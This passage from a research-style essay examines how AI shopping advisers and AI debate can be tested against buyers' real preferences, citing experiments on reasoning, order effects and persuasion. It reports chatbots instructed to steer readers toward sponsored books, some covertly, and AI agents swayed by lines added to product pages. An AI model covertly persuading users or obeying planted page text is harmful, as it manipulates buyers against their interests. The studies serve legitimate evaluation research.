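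There is also some evidence that people's stated weights are usable. Newell and Shanks describe experiments, including one of their own, in which participants rated how important each attribute was to them. Most participants chose the option with the highest total on their own ratings, whether they had deliberated, done a puzzle or chosen immediately. A helper who knew the ratings could usually have predicted the choice for these products. But the experimenters had invented the products as lists of attributes, so participants could only like or dislike what was on the list, whereas people can like or dislike a poster for other reasons.

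The limited evidence from 2025 and 2026 tests of AI shopping aids fits this division. JD.com's gains from splitting requests were on requirements that someone could check against a product page, such as "not Redmi". People in the sweater study only imagined shopping, so it doesn't show whether answering questions about features would have led them to a sweater they went on to wear. Other studies surveyed people right after shopping, and a survey at that point in the poster experiment would have missed the problem.

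The table shows what seems to predict whether step-by-step reasoning helps the buyer:

| Feature of the purchase | Likely effect | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its appeal is hard to put into words, as with posters and jam | Harm | Two small experiments with different standards |
| The buyer knows little about this kind of product | More harm | Suggestive, from the poster experiment |
| The buyer rates every attribute personally | Some harm | One experiment, on college courses |
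| There are few plausible reasons to like it | Little effect | An argument by Wilson and colleagues, who give a can opener as an example |
| It has strict requirements, such as a budget | Help | JD.com's results, and the theory of Dijksterhuis and colleagues |
| Its many attributes are measurable, and helpers do the measuring | Help | Mostly an argument from limited attention |

Most purchases have several of these features. A laptop has a battery life that helpers can look up and a keyboard that the buyer has to feel. A sensible procedure for choosing between two laptops would let the helpers split the first kind of question as finely as they like. For the second kind, the buyer would type on both laptops and say which one they prefer, without being asked why.

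### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether this division is right, an experimenter could give people a choice of products to keep. Half the participants would choose among posters and half among power banks, whose capacity, weight and charging speed anyone can measure. The experimenter would assign each person at random to one of four groups:

1. They write about something unrelated and then choose.
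2. They answer subquestions about each product, including why they like it, and then choose.
3. They choose first and answer the same subquestions afterwards.
4. They answer the subquestions, and helpers who have never met them use the answers to pick a product for them.

A month later, an interviewer who doesn't know which group each participant was in would ask how satisfied they are, show them the whole range again, and ask which item they would choose now. The experimenter would also need to record participants' ratings on the first day, because the disagreement between considered preference and later satisfaction shows up as a change between the two dates.

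The third group tests whether giving reasons does harm only by changing the choice, which the poster experiment left open. If so, this group should be as satisfied as the first. If it is less satisfied, explaining a preference itself takes away some of the pleasure, and an experimenter who asks buyers for reasons lowers the score of whatever procedure they are testing. The fourth group shows what is lost when the helpers receive only words.

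The poster experiment's gap of 0.73 standard deviations is probably too large, since small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate it. If the true gap is half as big, comparing the first two groups on posters alone would take about 120 people per group. Showing that the effect of giving reasons differs between posters and power banks would take about 235 per group if reasons hurt this much with posters and have no effect with power banks. If reasons helped with power banks as much as they hurt with posters, about 60 per group would be enough.

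At 235 per group, the full design needs 1,880 people. If a poster costs $20 and a power bank $40, the products would cost about $56,000, less than half the price of the headphones in the earlier comparison of two procedures. A first round with only the posters and the first three groups would need about 360 people and $7,200 worth of posters, and would show whether the 1993 result holds up.

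## Whether advisers can change what the buyer counts as right

Writing down reasons can change what a buyer wants, even when nobody is trying to influence them. Advisers also supply reasons, and an adviser wins if the buyer's wants shift toward the option they argue for. This is a problem for both the buyer and the measurement. If a debate changes what the buyer counts as a good holiday, an answer key collected afterwards will partly reflect which adviser argued better.

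### A question with too many good answers

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues continued the holiday example for a few moves after "Alaska" and "Bali". Alice says that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may and should change their mind after each move, because each adds a fact they had forgotten or didn't know. The debate ends when one adviser no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

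Critics of debate have no quarrel with the passport, but they point out that people want several different things from a holiday. Their objection goes like this:

1. Which of these things a judge thinks about depends on what the advisers mention, how they present it and in what order.
2. The same judge could therefore end one debate convinced that they have always been an explorer and should go to Alaska, and end another convinced that they love history and should go to Bali. They would mean it both times.
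3. An adviser wins or loses by the judge's verdict alone.
4. Each adviser's best play is to act as the tourist board for its destination.

None of this requires a lie, so it doesn't help the judge that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

Checking facts doesn't settle a dispute about which facts matter. The critics imagine an animal that is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog. One adviser says genes define a cat, while the other says the animal's role among people does. Both can support their case with details that the judge can verify, and the winner is whoever persuades the judge to accept their definition. "Is this a good travel laptop?" has the same problem if one adviser takes "travel" to mean long flights and the other takes it to mean working in hotel rooms.

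An adviser can win this way more easily when the buyer values the options almost equally. The buyer with a battery weight of 0.30 slightly prefers laptop B, and reaches a tie if an adviser moves 0.025 of the weight from speed to battery. An adviser would have to move about 0.26 from battery to speed to bring the traveller to a tie, which is more than half of the weight the traveller gives to battery life. So the buyers who are easiest to win over usually lose the least by switching.

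If a buyer's weights do change a lot, the loss depends on whether we use the old weights or the new ones. If an adviser talked the traveller into caring mostly about speed, buying B would mean a loss of 2.1 points by the old weights and none by the new ones. It isn't obvious which should count, because the traveller may have undervalued speed before, having never waited for a video to export, or may have been swayed by a good sales pitch.

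### Arguing that there is no answer

Irving and colleagues say that when a question is too hard to answer, the judge should reward an adviser who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Alice could argue, for example, that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To beat her, Bob would need to name an advantage of Bali that the judge doesn't think is offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska.

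The critics answer that the advisers would then argue about whether the question is ambiguous. Because most questions are somewhat ambiguous and few are completely ambiguous, each adviser would have some basis for its argument. An adviser who expects to lose would say that the destinations can't be compared, and one who expects to win would insist that they can.

Allowing this answer probably still helps, because a judge who finds both cases equally good can say so. An experimenter could include some dominated options to check whether judges use this answer sensibly. A judge who agrees that laptops A and C are too dissimilar to compare has accepted a bad argument, since A is better on every attribute.

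Some defenders of decomposition would change the answer to "You could be convinced that either Alaska or Bali is a good destination." Factored evaluation may be better than debate at confirming this, because it can use separate trees of subquestions to build the best case for each place. In a debate, the judge hears one case first, may be convinced by it, and would then deny that the other could have convinced them. If both cases are convincing separately, the experimenter can accept both answers or drop the question. But a good enough case for almost anywhere might convince a judge. Adding a destination that the buyer can't afford would be a useful test, because if judges accept that too, they are responding to the quality of the pitch.

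Another suggestion is to have a separate AI system forecast which destination the judge will choose, given which case they hear first. The forecast stays hidden until the debate is over so that it can't influence anyone. If outcomes forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the forecasts also distinguish between judges, experimenters could start to trust the system on new questions. It would predict persuasion, not which holiday is better, but its forecasts could still help sort questions. If a buyer has a 95% forecast chance of choosing Alaska in one order and 93% in the other, order hardly matters for that buyer. If the chances are 90% and 20%, the debate will reveal little about what the buyer wants.

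A more optimistic reply is that some vague questions have precise answers that most people don't know how to find. For example, someone who had never heard of integration might deny that there is a principled way to measure the area of a circle. Similarly, an adviser could perhaps win by explaining a theory of what makes a holiday enjoyable. But the person who proposed this also thought it extremely dangerous for AI systems to routinely teach judges how to think about a question.

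### Options that resist comparison

The weighted sum for the laptops puts every attribute on a single scale of value. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that such a scale exists, even for ordinary choices between cameras or flats.

In Walasek and Brown's example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure based on how often other researchers cite someone's papers) and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If research and teaching share no common scale, nobody can say whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. But the university can easily compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers. Walasek and Brown call research and teaching "covering values", meaning values that allow a comparison in a particular context.

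They think trade-offs make sense within one covering value. A buyer can weigh battery life against lightness because both make a laptop better for travel, but speed matters for editing. On this view, someone who both travels and edits has no hidden rate for trading one use against the other, and an adviser can succeed with the tourist-board strategy by getting them to see the laptop as a travel machine or as an editing machine.

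Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. Their argument is indirect: several puzzling findings, including preference reversals, are less surprising if people have no common scale and have to rely on rankings instead. But rankings on several values can't always be combined consistently. Suppose a buyer ranks three destinations like this:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
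| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wild scenery | Alaska | Ohio | Bali |
| Local culture | Bali | Alaska | Ohio |
| Low cost | Ohio | Bali | Alaska |

If the buyer prefers whichever destination wins on more of the values, Alaska beats Ohio, Ohio beats Bali, and Bali beats Alaska. No destination is best, so the argument that a debate of two statements finds the best one fails. Whichever destination Alice names, Bob can name one that beats it, so the second speaker always wins. This happens even though the judge can readily compare any two destinations, as the argument requires. Nobody knows how many buyers have preferences like these.

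### How far advisers move people

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reported that chatbots could shift consumers' preferences without people noticing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* shows how large the shift can be. In two experiments in early 2026, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The experimenters chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five leading AI models.

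| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
| --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% |

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they can't have suited the readers better than the rest. The difference in sponsored choices between the neutral and persuasive chatbots therefore means that persuasion changed the choice of at least a third of the buyers. Only 22% of the persuasive chatbot's users said they had noticed any bias. Raising doubts about the other books, or describing them flatly, predicted sponsored choices better than praising the sponsored ones did. In a debate, an opponent could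 have objected to these tactics.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. After the experimenters revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 percentage point in the search group.

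The researchers conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced participants. Participants may also have had little at stake. Both kinds of book came up in response to the reader's own requests, and among thousands of popular titles, several may have suited the reader equally well, so the question may have had too many good answers. Most participants also preferred a dollar to a book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Either way, an experimenter who used this choice to test the advice would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the chatbots.

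People also change opinions that they might be expected to hold more firmly than a taste in e-books. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text to someone trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

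| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. These results are a good reason to limit the length of advisers' statements, as debate does. Shopping chatbots generally have no such limit.

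When 2,782 people rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They gave 21 pence more than the control group after talking to an AI system, and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. If purchases work the same way, a buyer pays while the argument is persuasive and uses the product after the argument's effect has faded, like the students who took home the cat poster.

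These persuaders had no opponent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared a single adviser with two who debated each other. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and recorded their answers before seeing any argument. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote at most 100 words per turn and didn't know what the judge believed. After a debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, there was no real change (51.3% to 48.8%).

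So an opponent helps when there is a fact to find. Because Carro and colleagues had recorded the earlier answers, they could tell that the debate had caused the change, but they needed an answer key to know that the change was an improvement. An experimenter who watches a buyer switch from Bali to Alaska has only a record of the change, which doesn't show whether the new choice is better.

### Swapping the order

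An experiment could measure how much the advisers' presentation matters by giving every buyer the same cases for Alaska and Bali and randomizing which one they read first. Suppose that 70% choose Alaska when its case comes first and 40% when it comes second. Everyone had the same information, so the 30-point gap must come from the order.

Buyers can respond to the order in four ways, and the two percentages limit how common each one is:

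| Type of buyer | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses Alaska in either order | 10% | 40% |
| Chooses Bali in either order | 0% | 30% |
| Chooses whichever comes first | 30% | 60% |
| Chooses whichever comes second | 0% | 30% |

Reading order determines the answer for at least 30% of buyers, and could do so for as many as 90% if many of them favour whatever they read last. If each buyer has one right answer and the order is random, these buyers will be wrong half the time. The debate can then be right at most 85% of the time if order determines the answer for 30% of buyers, and at most 55% if it does so for 90%.

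By the same formula as for the satisfaction surveys, about 40 buyers per order would be enough to detect a gap this large. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 390 per order. Order may still matter if there is no gap, because buyers who favour the first case and buyers who favour the last one can cancel each other out. A large gap also doesn't prove that anyone chose badly, because some buyers may like both places equally and use the order to break the tie.

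The order in which advisers speak affects at least one AI judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 questions with no answer key, many of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the advisers took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The usual remedy is to have both advisers write at the same time and to show the judge their statements in both orders. When they did this, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Its own opinions seem to have largely outweighed the advisers' arguments.

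AI shopping agents are easier to sway than people. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of similar products in more than 80,000 trials, and gave the same pairs to 30 people. In some trials they added a line to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" The added lines raised a product's chance of being chosen by 9.9 percentage points with people and by up to 37 with the models. Seeing a product first made a difference of 4 points with people, which could be random variation. One model favoured the first product by 89 points, and another favoured the second by 35. An experimenter who uses such an agent in place of the buyer could easily mistake the agent's habits for the buyer's preferences.

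### What recording preferences first protects

The obvious defence is to write down what the buyer wants before any adviser speaks. How much this helps depends on the standard.

The buyer's considered preference is the standard that advisers can most easily change, because they are trying to change the buyer's mind. If the buyer judges the debate and the experimenter asks for their preference afterwards, a procedure that convinced every buyer would score 100% whatever it recommended. Recording the preference beforehand prevents this, but then buyers are marked wrong when a good argument changes their minds, as when a buyer writes down "Bali" and switches to Alaska after learning that their passport will arrive too late.

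An experimenter can reduce this problem by giving the buyer the facts from a neutral source before recording the preference. The experimenter could also test what caused a switch by giving the new fact, without the argument, to similar buyers who haven't heard the debate. If 20% of them switch, compared with 50% of those who heard the debate, then 20 points come from the fact and the other 30 from the way the advisers argued. Asking the buyer again months later would also help, if the effect of advice on purchases fades as it did for policies.

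Advisers have less influence over buyers' later satisfaction, but they can still affect it through what they promise and because buyers tend to like what they chose. Recording buyers' preferences before the advice doesn't prevent this, but it does show whether the satisfied buyers got what they had asked for. Some people wouldn't consider this influence a problem. If an adviser flatters a buyer into thinking of themselves as an explorer, and the buyer has a wonderful time in Alaska, then by the standard of satisfaction the advice was good.

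With expert tests, an adviser can change only how much the buyer cares about each result. This doesn't affect the answer key if it uses the testers' published weights. If the key uses the buyer's own weights, collecting them before the debate prevents the adviser from changing it.

Advisers can't change assigned preferences, so these are useful for measuring persuasion. Suppose participants hold the traveller's card, earn $1 per point, and talk to an adviser who wants to sell laptop B. If half of them switch from A to B, the adviser has cost participants an average of $1.05 each. Real buyers would probably be easier to persuade, because they have no card to check.

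A record of the buyer's preferences protects them from advisers' influence only on the points it mentions. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user didn't trust recommendations from experts, expert endorsements had almost no effect. But the agents treated stated preferences as all or nothing. If the profile said that the user was on a tight budget, they chose the cheaper product and largely ignored the ratings. A useful record would therefore include trade-offs, such as how much more the buyer would pay for four extra hours of battery life. Advisers could still appeal to anything the buyer left out, such as whether they are an explorer, which few people would think to write down.
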